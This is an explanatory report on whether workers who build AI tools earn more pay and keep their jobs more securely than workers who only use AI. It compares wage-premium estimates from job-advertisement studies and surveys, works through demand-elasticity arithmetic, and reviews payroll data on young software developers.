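# Does building AI tools protect workers better than using them? The evidence on pay, jobs and retraining

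## What AI users and AI builders do, and the claim about them

An AI user is a worker who does their own job with AI tools that other people made. An AI builder is a worker whose job is to make such tools, from a small automation for one office to the underlying models. Much of the career advice that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 told office workers to become good users. The best-known line of that advice is that AI won't replace you, but someone who uses AI will. Hammouda and Imran, in *Not Everyone Who Learns AI Will Be Saved*, trace it to a 2017 remark by the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz, who was speaking only of radiologists. Karim Lakhani of Harvard extended it to everyone else in 2023, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, then made it famous.

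The more recent advice is that workers who want to be safe should learn to build AI tools as well as use them. This advice is mostly for knowledge workers, whose main output is information, analysis, text, code or decisions.

### One paralegal, four kinds of work

A paralegal in a mid-sized law firm might draft with a chatbot that someone else built. She is still doing legal work when she asks it for a first version of a letter or a summary of a witness statement, corrects the result and passes it to the lawyer.

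After some months she sets up an automation for the office. When a supplier contract arrives in a shared mailbox, a model compares its clauses with the firm's standard terms, marks the differences and sends a list to a lawyer for approval. She spends most of her effort writing down her colleagues' unwritten rules and deciding where a person has to check. The legal department of the AI company Anthropic works in a similar way. According to Anthropic (2025), the lawyer Mark Pike, who does not know how to code, worked with his colleagues to make a tool that marketing staff use to check their copy against the department's past guidance before a lawyer reads it. They made another that assesses employees' requests to take outside work and sends a recommendation to a lawyer.

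The paralegal could go on to build a product on an existing model. Her software would send documents to a model that another company owns and add an interface for lawyers, a store of precedents, access controls, and tests that catch wrong answers before a customer sees them. Jamie Tso came close to doing this. The International Legal Technology Association (ILTA) says that Tso, then a senior associate at the law firm Clifford Chance, began with the no-code automation tools in the firm's Microsoft subscription. By late 2025 he was sharing tools that did what major vendors' products do. He has since left the firm and, according to ABA Journal's *Legal Rebels Podcast*, co-founded LegalQuants, a network of lawyers and law students who build their own technology.

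The last kind of work is on the models themselves. She would assemble training data, adjust a model's internal parameters so that it reads contracts better, and run experiments to check whether it does. This is a different occupation, with its own mathematics and entry requirements.

People who automate work with AI can be users or builders, depending on how much of their job it takes up. A paralegal who spends an afternoon a month on her office's automations is an AI user with a useful sideline. If the firm reassigns her client files so that she can work on automations full time, she becomes an AI builder. A study of advertised jobs for AI developers is therefore a poor guide to what the sideline is worth.

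### How AI-written code blurred the line

Building software used to require knowing a programming language or getting help from someone who did. Models that write code from plain instructions have removed much of that requirement. In February 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for a conversational way of making software in which the person largely stops inspecting the code. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) notes that novices and people outside software now work this way too. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a professor of primary education with no programming background who wrote a specification in Romanian, had Google's tool generate the application, tested it and worked through the bugs. The tool made significant mistakes, but she ended up with a working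 app. Bloomberg Government's *Vibe Coding Taught 1Ls as Much About AI Limits as AI Potential* (2026) reports that every first-year law student at Case Western Reserve University now has to design and prototype a legal tool.

Usage data point the same way, with the large qualification that they come from Codex, an OpenAI product that began as a tool for programmers. Codex is an agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks, whereas a chatbot mainly answers questions. By June 2026 it had more than 5 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), knowledge workers made up about 20 percent of them and were growing more than three times as fast as developers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that engineering or coding made up more than a quarter of the work the company's business staff did with Codex.

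OpenAI's staff are unusual, though, because they have unlimited use of the tool, training sessions and managers who want them to use it. Outside the company, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that 17.3 percent of users on organisational accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days. Codex produced 1.9 percent of the average legal user's AI output, measured in tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. It produced 17.6 percent of the output of all legal users combined, so a few of them must use it very heavily. Some of that use is drafting rather than building. Lawyers and paralegals can therefore move from using AI to building with it, but few do so yet.

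The ability to produce code with AI has spread further than the ability to check it. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) reports a survey of 162 vibe coders, including non-coders, novices and professional developers. General awareness that AI-written code carries risks was common across the groups, but the ability to evaluate, debug and verify the code still depended on experience. The paralegal can probably make her contract automation work, but she may not notice if it skips a certain kind of indemnity clause.

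### The claim at its strongest

People who recommend building AI tools often speak of "moving up the value chain". A value chain is the sequence of steps that turns inputs into something a customer pays for, with each step adding value and keeping a share of the final price. For AI in law, the chain runs from chips to models, legal products, a firm's own workflows, and finally the paralegal working on a client's file. Moving up means shifting to work that fewer people can do, at a step that keeps more of the money. When people talk about AI, they usually mean moving away from work on client files and towards work on models. The firm at each step receives the money first and may then share it with its workers.

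Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has made the most careful case. It rests on an old distinction in labour economics. AI substitutes for workers when it does their tasks, and complements them when it makes their remaining work more valuable. His example in *How not to lose your job to AI* (80,000 Hours, June 2025) is the cash machine. It took over counting money, and the number of tellers per bank branch fell from 21 to 13. But branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and total teller employment rose for two decades while tellers spent their time talking to customers. Cash machines had complemented tellers, but online banking then substituted for them by replacing branch visits altogether, and employment fell.

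Todd derives from this four criteria for a skill that will gain value: it should be hard for AI to do, needed to put AI to work, hard for other people to learn, and used to produce something the world would buy much more of at a lower price. He thinks directing AI systems does well on these criteria, and his single piece of practical advice is to "learn to deploy AI to solve real problems", either in one's present job or at a young company that makes AI applications. He also argues that work on the models themselves becomes more valuable as AI does, because making AI one percent better is then worth more.

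Todd files his advice under "using AI", but the abilities he lists, such as writing clear specifications, designing systems of AI workers and building in error checks, belong to the paralegal who automates her office or builds a product, and have little to do with drafting letters. He does not tell anyone to become a programmer. He lists coding among the skills with an uncertain future, although he thinks that spending a month or two learning it may have become more worthwhile than before. In a podcast interview that 80,000 Hours published in May 2026, he described engineers who each now managed some ten AI agents and whose scarce skill was reviewing the code. He expects such bottleneck skills to rise in value until AI can do nearly everything, which would protect workers for an unknown length of time, and he advises people to benefit from the rise and then move on.

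Tuck School of Business' *The Builder's Advantage* (2025) offers more exhortation than economics. It argues that AI now does the analysis junior professionals used to deliver, so their value has to come from acting on it. Its example is Hernan Orvalle, a business student who saw Samsung demonstrate an app that reads nutritional values from photographs of food. Within days he had built a working version, starting by asking ChatGPT how to install the programming language Python. Tuck advises workers to build a portfolio of such projects, including internal tools for their employer that are in nobody's job description, and not to worry about becoming technical experts. The example is thin evidence because it does not cover what the prototype did for Orvalle's pay or job prospects. Tuck also acknowledges that the payroll study behind its warning to young workers does not capture people who became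 builders.

Popular advice is blunter. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2026), in *Can you tinker your way out of the permanent underclass?*, quotes a viral post, "The Normie Handbook for Escaping the Permanent Underclass", which urged workers to automate their workflows and build custom automations or sink. In Bloomberg Government's *In-House Legal Teams Brace for AI-Fueled Transformation in 2026*, Patricija Corey, who manages legal operations at a cybersecurity company, says she expects the legal departments that stand out to be those that build their own solutions without waiting for outside help.

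The argument that building AI tools protects workers better than using them is a serious one. A paralegal who drafts with a chatbot competes with a tool that gets better at drafting every few months. If she builds automations, that improvement helps her, because each better model lets them do more. Few people know both the legal work and the tools, and an office that gets one good automation will think of more that it wants.

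### What has to be true for the advice to work

Five conditions have to hold together, and any one of them can fail while the others are met.

1. The pay gap between builders and users comes from the skill itself. If builders earn more because they had better degrees to begin with, or work for richer firms in dearer cities, the paralegal who learns to build acquires none of that.
2. Employers go on needing builders. The models that let a paralegal make software without a programmer also let a firm manage with fewer builders, unless cheaper software makes it want a great deal more software.
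3. The skill keeps its value for long enough to repay the effort of learning it. Piper objects that the tools change too fast for any early adopter's advantage to last.
4. The builder keeps part of the gain. When a firm's lawyers build tools around their own expertise, those tools become "proprietary competitive assets", in the words of ILTA, and the assets are the firm's. A paralegal whose automation saves a thousand hours a year may get a raise, or a smaller team. The same question arises for AI trainers, usually contractors, who write, rate or correct the material from which models learn.
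5. A worker in another job can make the move. Automating her own office is upskilling for the paralegal, that is, learning more for her present occupation. Becoming a machine-learning engineer is reskilling, learning the work of a different one. The distance is shorter to an adjacent occupation, whose tasks and skills overlap heavily with hers, such as running legal technology for a firm.

The last condition is in tension with the third. If a business student can build an app within days of having the idea, the move is feasible for him but also for his classmates, and a skill anyone can learn in a week is unlikely to pay well for long. Todd's requirement that the skill be hard for others to learn is difficult to reconcile with Tuck's encouragement that everyone can do it. The advice may hold best where building is easy but knowing what to build is hard, which would favour the experienced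 paralegal over the newcomer.

### Three meanings of protection

"Protects" can mean that a worker earns more, is less likely to lose her job, or recovers more easily if she does lose it. A worker can have one of these protections without the others. A builder at a start-up may earn a high salary, lose the job when the money runs out and find another within a month. A paralegal in a county office who has never built an AI tool may earn little, keep her job for twenty years and then struggle badly if the county closes the office. She would then be a displaced worker, meaning someone who loses a job because the employer cuts or moves the work, not through any fault of their own.

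Evidence for one kind of protection is therefore not evidence for another. Much of the debate is about the wage premium, the percentage by which pay is higher for jobs or workers with a given skill than for comparable ones without it. The premium measures earnings, not layoffs, and it could even accompany more layoffs, since cutting expensive staff saves more money. Showing that builders keep their jobs requires data on who lost theirs, and a claim about recovery requires data that follow people after the loss.

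### Why exposure is not a forecast

Discussions of who is at risk usually start from AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Researchers estimate it in several ways. The economist Mike Webb compared the wording of patents with descriptions of the tasks in each job. In an OpenAI study, human experts and AI models rated tasks by how well a language model could perform them. Neither method measures whether an occupation builds AI. Programming was among the most exposed tasks in OpenAI's study, so people who build AI tools can be as exposed as people who use them.

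High exposure is also compatible with AI being either a substitute for workers or a complement to them. In the 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd said radiologists spend about a third of their time analysing images. If AI speeds up a share s of the working time by a factor k, each case takes 1 − s + s/k of the original time. With an exposure of one third and image reading twice as fast, that is five sixths, so a radiologist can handle 20 percent more cases. Even if image reading took no time, the gain would be limited to 50 percent. Whether hospitals then employ fewer radiologists depends on demand. With a 20 percent gain, they need fewer if the number of cases grows by less than 20 percent, and more if it grows by more than that.

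### Selection, and how to deal with it

Suppose that paralegals who have built automations earn $70,000 and those who have not earn $60,000. Building may explain only part of the $10,000 gap, because people who teach themselves to build probably differ from other paralegals in ways that also affect pay. They may be more ambitious, or work for firms that pay well and buy good software. If they would have earned $67,000 anyway, building added $3,000 and the other $7,000 came from those differences. Economists call this problem selection, and it also affects estimates of what courses achieve, because people who enrol and finish differ from those who never applied.

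One remedy is a matched comparison, such as the one in *New Skills, Higher Pay?* (Koll, Li and Tavares, 2026). It used more than 53 million American job advertisements and compared those in the same detailed occupation, industry, county and year, adjusting for the number of skills each one listed. It separated "AI Developer" skills, for making AI tools, from "AI User" skills, for working with them, which is close to the distinction between builders and users. Matching removes only the differences that researchers can see. An employer who asks for developer skills may also have a harder project in mind and want a stronger candidate, and matching would not account for that. Advertisements also give the posted wage, which can differ from what the person hired receives.

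Random assignment also deals with the hidden differences. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) had 1,725 professionals with hiring experience in Britain and the United States make 22,195 comparisons between computer-generated CVs. The CVs listed no AI skills, AI skills the candidate claimed without a certificate, or AI skills certified by a company, professional body or university. Because the researchers decided which CVs listed the skills, a candidate's drive or family background could not explain the recruiters' preferences. However, the candidates were invented, so the study did not measure actual hiring or pay.

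For retraining, the equivalent is a randomised trial. A programme with more applicants than places holds a lottery, and researchers compare the later earnings of everyone who won a place, including those who dropped out, with the earnings of everyone who did not. If enough people enter the lottery, the two groups should differ on average only in the offer of training. The result applies only to the kind of people who applied, and a trial with a few hundred places cannot show how pay for a skill would change if a hundred thousand paralegals learned it in the same year.

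## How much more AI builders are paid

Employers advertise modestly higher pay for people who can build AI tools than for people who can use them. American job advertisements from 2020 to 2024 offered about 9 percent more pay for skills in developing AI and about 4 percent more for skills in using it. Other estimates of the pay premium for "AI skills" run as high as 62 percent. The estimates differ mainly because they compare different jobs, and the largest ones are weak evidence of what a worker would gain by learning the skill.

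### What American advertisements offer

The 9 and 4 percent come from Koll and colleagues, who used job advertisements that the data company Lightcast collects from job boards and employers' websites. They looked only at the 2,046 skills they classed as new. A skill counts as new if fewer than 1 percent of the advertisements that named it between 2010 and 2024 appeared in the first two years. ChatGPT and TikTok qualify, but Microsoft Office does not. Starting from the list of AI skills in Stanford's AI Index, they had ChatGPT class each new skill as a developer skill, a user skill or unrelated to AI.

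Jobs are sorted into the AI groups only roughly. According to Koll and colleagues, the new skills employers want from managers are mostly in data analytics and cloud computing, such as Tableau, Power BI and Amazon Web Services, and many of these skills count as AI-related. A job can therefore be placed in an AI group because of a data tool. The paralegal who automates her office could fall into either group, depending on which tools her employer names.

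The researchers measured pay as the midpoint of the advertised range, converted to an hourly rate. Their main comparison adjusts for the average pay of each firm in each year, and likewise for each detailed occupation and each county. It shows, for example, whether a law firm's advertisement for a paralegal with developer skills offers more than expected for that firm, occupation and county. Developer skills add 9.2 percent to advertised pay, user skills 4.0 percent and new skills unrelated to AI 2.9 percent.

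A stricter version compares only advertisements that share the same occupation, industry, county and year, and still adjusts for each firm's pay level. About 7.5 million of the 53 million advertisements drop out because they have no match. The developer premium falls to 5.9 percent and the user premium to 1.4 percent.

In the main comparison, a job that pays $80,000 and requires no new skills would pay about $87,370 with developer skills and $83,230 with user skills, a gap of $4,140. In the stricter comparison, the figures are $84,710 and $81,130, a gap of $3,580. Most of the user premium disappears under the closer match, but the builder's lead over the user hardly changes. This is the best available evidence that employers pay more for building AI tools than for using them.

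Other results in the same study weaken the case that the 9 percent premium is specific to AI. New information technology skills of every kind also carry a premium of about 9 percent, so employers may be paying for up-to-date technical ability. The premium also grows with the number of new skills, from 3.0 percent for advertisements with exactly one to 10.6 percent for those with four or more, compared with advertisements that have none. People who develop AI usually need several tools together, so part of their premium is probably for the whole set, and a worker who has finished one course has only part of that set.

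Across all new skills, the premium is about 6 percent for managers but only 2 to 3 percent for clerical staff. Advertisements with a new job title but no new skills pay very slightly less than others, so these data give no reason to expect higher pay for a paralegal who is renamed a "legal AI engineer" but does the same work.

### What AI programmers earn in Europe

A survey can show what people say they earn, rather than what employers offer in advertisements. *Are Artificial Intelligence (AI) Skills a Reward or a Gamble?* (Pouliakas, Santangelo and Dupire, 2025) uses a survey of about 46,000 employees in the European Union, Norway and Iceland. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, ran it in the spring of 2021. The paper defines an AI programmer as someone who had written code at work in the previous month and used AI methods such as machine learning in the programs. This definition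 excludes people who only use AI tools.

The main comparison is between AI programmers and programmers who did not use AI methods. It therefore measures what AI adds to the pay of someone who already builds software, which is narrower than the pay gap between people who build AI tools and people who use them. AI programmers earned about 8 percent more per hour than other programmers of the same age, sex, education and country. The difference shrinks to about 4 percent when the comparison also accounts for time with the employer, industry, occupation, job difficulty and whether pay depends on performance.

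AI programmers had a larger pay advantage over people who do not program at all, at 12 to 24 percent. But programmers who did not use AI methods also earned 7 to 15 percent more than non-programmers. For an office worker who cannot code, more than half of the advantage would therefore come from becoming a programmer and the rest from AI. The American result for information technology skills is consistent with this.

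Pouliakas and colleagues also tried to explain why AI programmers earn more than other workers with at least an upper secondary education. They estimated how much pay usually rises with each characteristic, such as a higher degree, then calculated how much of the pay gap came from AI programmers having more of these characteristics. Age, sex, education and country alone left 87 percent of the gap unexplained, and adding all the job characteristics reduced that to 43 percent. The skill demands of the job explained more of the gap than anything else. The unexplained part may include a reward for AI skill, but it would also include the effects of ambition, a richer employer or anything else the survey did not cover.

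AI programmers' pay varies widely around the average. The best-paid quarter earned more than €20.33 an hour after tax, compared with €18.48 for other programmers. The worst-paid quarter had no advantage, earning less than €8.08, compared with €8.11. Part of the spread is due to pooling rich and poor countries, and part is due to how employers pay. Some 72 percent of AI programmers received bonuses, commissions, profit shares, stock options or other pay that varied with performance, compared with 46 percent of other programmers and 26 percent of non-programmers. Performance pay, which can fall in a bad year, accounted for roughly 15 percent of AI programmers' higher earnings.

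The premium over other programmers was also larger for women, at 11.6 percent, than for men, at 3.5 percent. Pouliakas and colleagues suggest this is because women with AI skills are scarcer.

Some respondents probably misunderstood the survey's question about AI, which weakens all these estimates. About half of the programmers said they used AI methods, and AI programmers made up 7.9 percent of the sample but only 1.5 percent of the people interviewed by telephone. Nearly 6 percent of the AI programmers worked in elementary occupations, such as cleaning and labouring. Such mistakes put people in the wrong group, which would tend to make the pay premium look smaller than it is. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so it describes machine learning specialists at a time when few other people had any reason to build with AI.

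### Why the headline figures are so much larger

PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* puts the wage premium for AI skills at 62 percent, up from 57 percent a year earlier. PwC drew on more than a billion job advertisements, 449 million of which it lists as American. It illustrates the figure with two lawyers, only one of whom has AI skills, and the full report uses the phrase "comparable roles".

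To calculate the pay gap, PwC divided the job advertisements in each of 16 sectors into those that name at least one AI skill and those that name none. It compared the average advertised pay of the two groups, then averaged the gaps across the sectors. PwC says it did not control for education, experience or location. It also did not compare jobs within the same occupation, so a machine-learning engineer at a law firm is compared with the firm's receptionists as well as its lawyers.

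A sector's mix of jobs can make its "AI premium" much larger than what a worker would gain from learning AI skills. Suppose a sector has 1,000 advertisements for office jobs at $60,000 and 100 for software jobs at $100,000, and AI skills add exactly 5 percent to pay in both. Ten of the office advertisements and 50 of the software ones list AI skills. Average pay is then $98,000 in those 60 advertisements and about $61,900 in the other 1,040. The sector's AI premium is 58 percent, although no worker would gain more than 5 percent by adding AI skills in her current job.

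PwC's results by sector fit this account. The premium is 16 percent in government and 118 percent in consumer markets, where the AI jobs are presumably for data and software specialists and many other jobs are in shops. The premium also mixes builders with users, because PwC counts both machine learning and prompt engineering (writing instructions for a model) as AI skills.

*Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2026) makes a closer comparison and still finds a premium of almost 30 percent by the end of 2025. It uses about ten million American job advertisements and counts one as AI-related if it names any of 279 skills. The estimate controls for industry, required education and experience, state and time, but not for occupation or employer. An engineer and an accountant in the same industry, with the same degree and years of experience, therefore count as comparable.

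The premium rose most at small and medium-sized firms, from between 15 and 20 percent before ChatGPT to nearly 30 percent. An AI job may differ more from the other jobs at a small firm than from those at a large one, which Castaneda and colleagues give as one explanation that doesn't depend on a rising price for AI skills.

Estimates of the pay premium are much smaller when they compare jobs within the same occupation. Revelio Labs' *In the Age of Vibe Coding* (2025) used a random sample of one million American job advertisements from 2025 and controlled for role, seniority, state and industry. It found a premium of 6.2 percent for AI skills and 8.2 percent for programming skills.

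| Source | What it compares | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| PwC | AI and other advertisements in the same sector | 62% |
| Castaneda and colleagues | Advertisements with the same industry, state, education and experience | Almost 30% |
| Revelio Labs | Advertisements with the same role, seniority, industry and state | 6.2% |
| Koll and colleagues, main comparison | Advertisements after allowing for firm, occupation and county | 9.2% to build, 4.0% to use |
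| Koll and colleagues, stricter comparison | The same, within one occupation, industry and county at once | 5.9% to build, 1.4% to use |
| Pouliakas and colleagues | AI programmers and other programmers | 4–8% |

The choice of comparison is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The estimates also use different lists of skills and data from different years. Koll and colleagues' data end in 2024, while the premium Castaneda and colleagues measured was still rising in 2025. But Revelio Labs' data are also from 2025, and its figure is about a fifth of Castaneda and colleagues'.

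### A premium that almost disappears

Even a careful comparison of pay can depend on a technical choice. Xiang (2026), in *Digital Skill Premia, Wage Dispersion, and Skill Complementarity*, examined about 821,000 job advertisements with stated salaries that publicly listed Chinese companies published between 2016 and 2025. After adjusting for city, year, industry, education and experience, the study found that companies offered roughly 26 to 44 percent more when they asked for AI or machine-learning skills.

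These figures, like the American ones, use the midpoint of the advertised range. If a firm advertises 20,000 to 40,000 yuan a month and hires nearly everyone at 22,000, the midpoint of 30,000 overstates what people earn. The problem is worse for AI jobs, whose ranges were on average twice as wide (11,676 yuan against 5,750). Xiang therefore sorted the advertisements into ten groups by the width of the range and compared only those in the same group, which reduced the premium to 1.1 percent. A second correction, which left out the highest-paying and lowest-paying fifths of the advertisements, gave a premium of 17 to 18 percent.

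Judging by the rest of the data, the first correction seems to go too far, and Xiang does not conclude that AI skills are worth almost nothing. Pay ranges tend to be wider in yuan when pay is higher. A job at 20,000 to 30,000 yuan and a job at 40,000 to 60,000 yuan both vary by 20 percent around the midpoint, but the second range is twice as wide. Comparing only jobs with equally wide ranges therefore removes much of the real pay difference along with the distortion.

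The advertised minimum for AI jobs was also about 41 percent higher, so wide pay ranges alone don't explain the high midpoint. Xiang split the advertisements into four groups by the width of their pay range and estimated a premium of between 11 and 16 percent within each group. The second correction probably also understates the premium, because leaving out the best-paid fifth removes many of the best AI jobs.

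The American data allow a cleaner test, because some 18 million of the advertisements in Koll and colleagues' sample state a single figure for pay rather than a range, so no midpoint is needed. In these advertisements, the premium for new skills of all kinds was 3.1 percent instead of 4.4 percent on the main comparison, and 1.4 percent instead of 2.4 percent on the stricter one, a reduction of roughly 30 to 40 percent. Koll and colleagues ran this check only for new skills as a whole, so how much it would reduce the developer premium is unknown.

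In Koll and colleagues' estimates, a job that requires both developer and user skills pays both premiums, so an experienced AI user who added developer skills would earn the full 9 percent on top of the 4 she already has. In Xiang's Chinese data, advertised jobs that required both AI and programming skills paid 57.1 percent more, somewhat less than the 61.1 percent sum of the two separate premiums. Overlapping skills seem to be worth a little less together, so she would probably gain less than the full 9 percent.

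### What the comparisons leave out

Selection remains the main reason to doubt that a worker who learns to build would receive the whole premium. In the American data, advertisements with new skills offered 6.5 percent more before Koll and colleagues allowed for differences between firms, and about 4.3 percent more afterwards. The figure fell because firms that pay well are also more likely to ask for new skills. A worker who learns the skill but stays with a firm that pays badly does not get the difference.

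Their comparison also does not control for the education or experience that an advertisement requires. Even a detailed occupation includes junior and senior jobs, so if employers ask for developer skills mainly in the senior ones, some of the 9 percent is pay for seniority. Castaneda and colleagues, in the other American study, control for education and experience but not for occupation. Revelio Labs accounts for both occupation and seniority, so its 6.2 percent is a useful check, but that figure combines builders and users.

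One set of estimates points in the other direction. Koll and colleagues tried to isolate the demand for new skills that comes from technological breakthroughs by counting the breakthrough patents from 2010 to 2016 that relate to the skills in each job advertisement. With this method, the premium for new skills rose to between 11 and 25 percent, and to more than 60 percent when they gave heavily cited patents more weight. They take this to mean that their ordinary estimates are conservative. But the method works only if these patents affect pay solely through new skills, and advertisements linked to many of them are probably for jobs that are more demanding in other ways too. The estimates also change too much with the weighting to be a reliable basis for career decisions.

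None of these studies observes the same person before and after learning to build, and the experiment with invented CVs did not measure pay.

Koll and colleagues cite research by Hazell and Taska which found that wages in Lightcast's job advertisements closely track what newly hired Americans earn. But only about 36 percent of the advertisements in Castaneda and colleagues' sample give a salary. The advertised wages also apply to people who are changing jobs, and an employer has no obligation to match them for an employee who learns AI skills in her current job.

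On the other hand, if AI builders in America receive bonuses and shares as often as AI programmers in Europe do, the salary ranges in advertisements understate their total pay.

### What a worker could expect

Someone who learns to build AI tools and moves to a job that requires the skill within her own occupation can reasonably expect a raise of 3 to 9 percent. The top of that range is Koll and colleagues' main estimate. The bottom is a rough calculation based on their stricter estimate of 5.9 percent and the assumption that the developer premium shrinks as much as the premium for all new skills does in job advertisements with a single pay figure. On an $80,000 salary, the raise would be about $2,700 to $7,400 a year. Her advantage over a colleague who is merely good at using AI is probably no more than about $4,000.

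The paralegal who automates her office and keeps her job cannot count on higher pay. The studies measure what employers offer for vacancies or pay to professional programmers, so they don't cover her situation. To earn more, she would have to persuade her firm to regrade her job or use the automations to get an offer elsewhere.

If she retrained as a machine-learning engineer, her pay could rise by far more than 9 percent, and PwC's 62 percent figure is closer to measuring that kind of change. But most of the increase would come from the pay difference between the two occupations. She would have to fund the years it takes to meet the new occupation's entry requirements, and she would then start as a junior among more experienced engineers.

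All these estimates also describe pay at one point in time, and a premium can fade as more people learn the skill. Most of the American data come from before 2025, when non-programmers began to build AI tools using models that write code from plain-language instructions.

A pay premium is not evidence of job security either, because job advertisements come only from employers who are hiring and the European survey covered only people who had a job. High pay can even be compensation for risk. Castaneda and colleagues cite Danish research by Humlum and others in which workers at higher-paying firms reported better perks and more flexibility, but also a greater risk of being laid off.

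## Whether demand for builders holds up when AI can write code

American employers are advertising more software jobs than they did in early 2025, but they mostly want experienced people. Employment of the youngest software developers has fallen by about a fifth since late 2022, while employment of older developers has grown. This is a problem for workers who are advised to learn to build AI tools, because people who change occupation usually start in junior jobs.

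Most of the evidence is about software developers. They are the closest match to AI builders in job statistics, although many of them make software unrelated to AI.

### Why faster builders can mean more jobs or fewer

Suppose AI lets each builder produce *a* times as much as before. If builders' pay stays the same and competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, the price of software falls to 1/*a* of its old level. The effect on jobs then depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how strongly customers respond to a change in price. If elasticity is constant, customers buy *a*^*e* times as much software. Since each builder produces *a* times as much, firms need *a*^(*e* − 1) times as many builders. The results below assume that AI doubles each builder's output.

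| Elasticity of demand | Software bought | Builders needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | 0.50 times as many |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as much | 0.71 times as many |
| 1 | 2 times as much | No change |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as much | 1.41 times as many |

If AI halves the time it takes to build an automation, a law firm that wants exactly ten automations at any price will need half as much of its builders' time, because its elasticity of demand is zero. A firm with many tasks that weren't worth automating at the old price could have an elasticity well above 1, and would then need more builders than before.

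The table assumes that the AI is free. Suppose a builder costs her firm $800 a day, and AI tools double her output for another $400 a day. What she used to produce in a day now costs $600, so the price falls by a quarter instead of a half. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy only 54 percent more software, and firms need 23 percent fewer builders.

AI bills can be larger than that. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day. AI researchers are an extreme case, and OpenAI presumably pays much less than list price to run its own models, but a large enough AI bill can still turn a gain in jobs into a loss.

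Firms may also keep part of the saving, so prices fall less and customers buy less than they would if firms passed it all on. The elasticity is unlikely to stay constant, because even a firm with a long list of tasks to automate eventually runs out of ones worth automating.

The formula also assumes that every piece of software still needs some human work. If AI does a share s of the work at no cost and people do the rest, output per builder rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). It doubles when AI does half the work and rises tenfold when AI does nine tenths. At an elasticity of 1.5, a tenfold rise would more than triple the number of builders. But once AI does the last tenth too, firms need no builders, however much software customers buy. Employment can therefore keep growing until shortly before it collapses. Bank teller jobs followed a similar pattern, growing after cash machines arrived and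 declining with online banking.

Until then, the work that AI cannot do limits the gain, as it does for radiologists. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, similarly argues that faster coding can raise builders' output only so far if the rest of their work is a strict bottleneck.

### What payrolls and job advertisements show

The most closely watched job counts come from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026). They use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, and follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. The researchers sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using the task ratings from the OpenAI study.

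Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI. It grew by about 10 percent in the other three groups. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations. The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of those aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent.

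The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, which made it harder for newcomers to find a job. The combined rate at which young workers resigned or were dismissed has fallen since 2022, by at least as much in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed fifth.

These figures cover more than builders. The most exposed fifth of occupations includes accountants, receptionists and paralegals as well as software developers, and the gap is almost the same without computer occupations. A paralegal who retrains as a developer therefore moves from one of the most exposed occupations to another.

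Employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell 20 percent between late 2022 and September 2025, according to a January 2026 presentation by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), which gives the clearest figure for developers alone. In October 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which the same team updates monthly, still showed a steep drop in employment for that age group, along with a modest drop in the next-youngest groups and growth among older developers.

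It is uncertain how much of this AI caused, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive. Their main caveat is that exposed occupations employ more graduates, and graduate occupations have done worse in general. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves that to 9 points. The lower figure is better if graduate jobs suffered for reasons other than AI, such as the pandemic's disruption of schooling. But if AI is good at exactly what people learn in formal education, the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect, and the 18-point figure is better.

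The trend also began before ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, the most exposed fifth of occupations did unusually well, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed. It has since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the pandemic boom, which was over by November 2022. The other 17 left young workers in exposed occupations below their earlier position.

Interest rates may also have played a part. *What is really happening to jobs*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites two papers that found hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve raised rates in March 2022 but before ChatGPT was released. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added their fullest set of controls to an earlier version of the study, the decline became notable only in 2024. AI is a more plausible cause of the decline from 2024 on, because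 the models were better and more firms used them.

ADP's clients are not typical of the whole economy either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in ADP's payroll data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large national survey. Much of the difference comes from education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where most builders and many other knowledge workers work, the gaps in the two sources are similar, at 23 and 21 points.

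Job advertisements show a recovery in demand for developers. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported in July 2026 that American software postings had risen by almost 15 percent since late February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code. Postings of all kinds fell by 7 percent over the same period. The rise in software postings coincided with a large improvement in AI's ability to write software. Software jobs' share of postings has also been rising in most of the other large economies Indeed examined, though not in Germany or France.

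The recovery began from a very low level. Software postings rose from about 63 percent of their February 2020 level to 72.5 percent, while postings overall were back at their February 2020 level. Software postings would have to rise by another 38 percent to recover fully.

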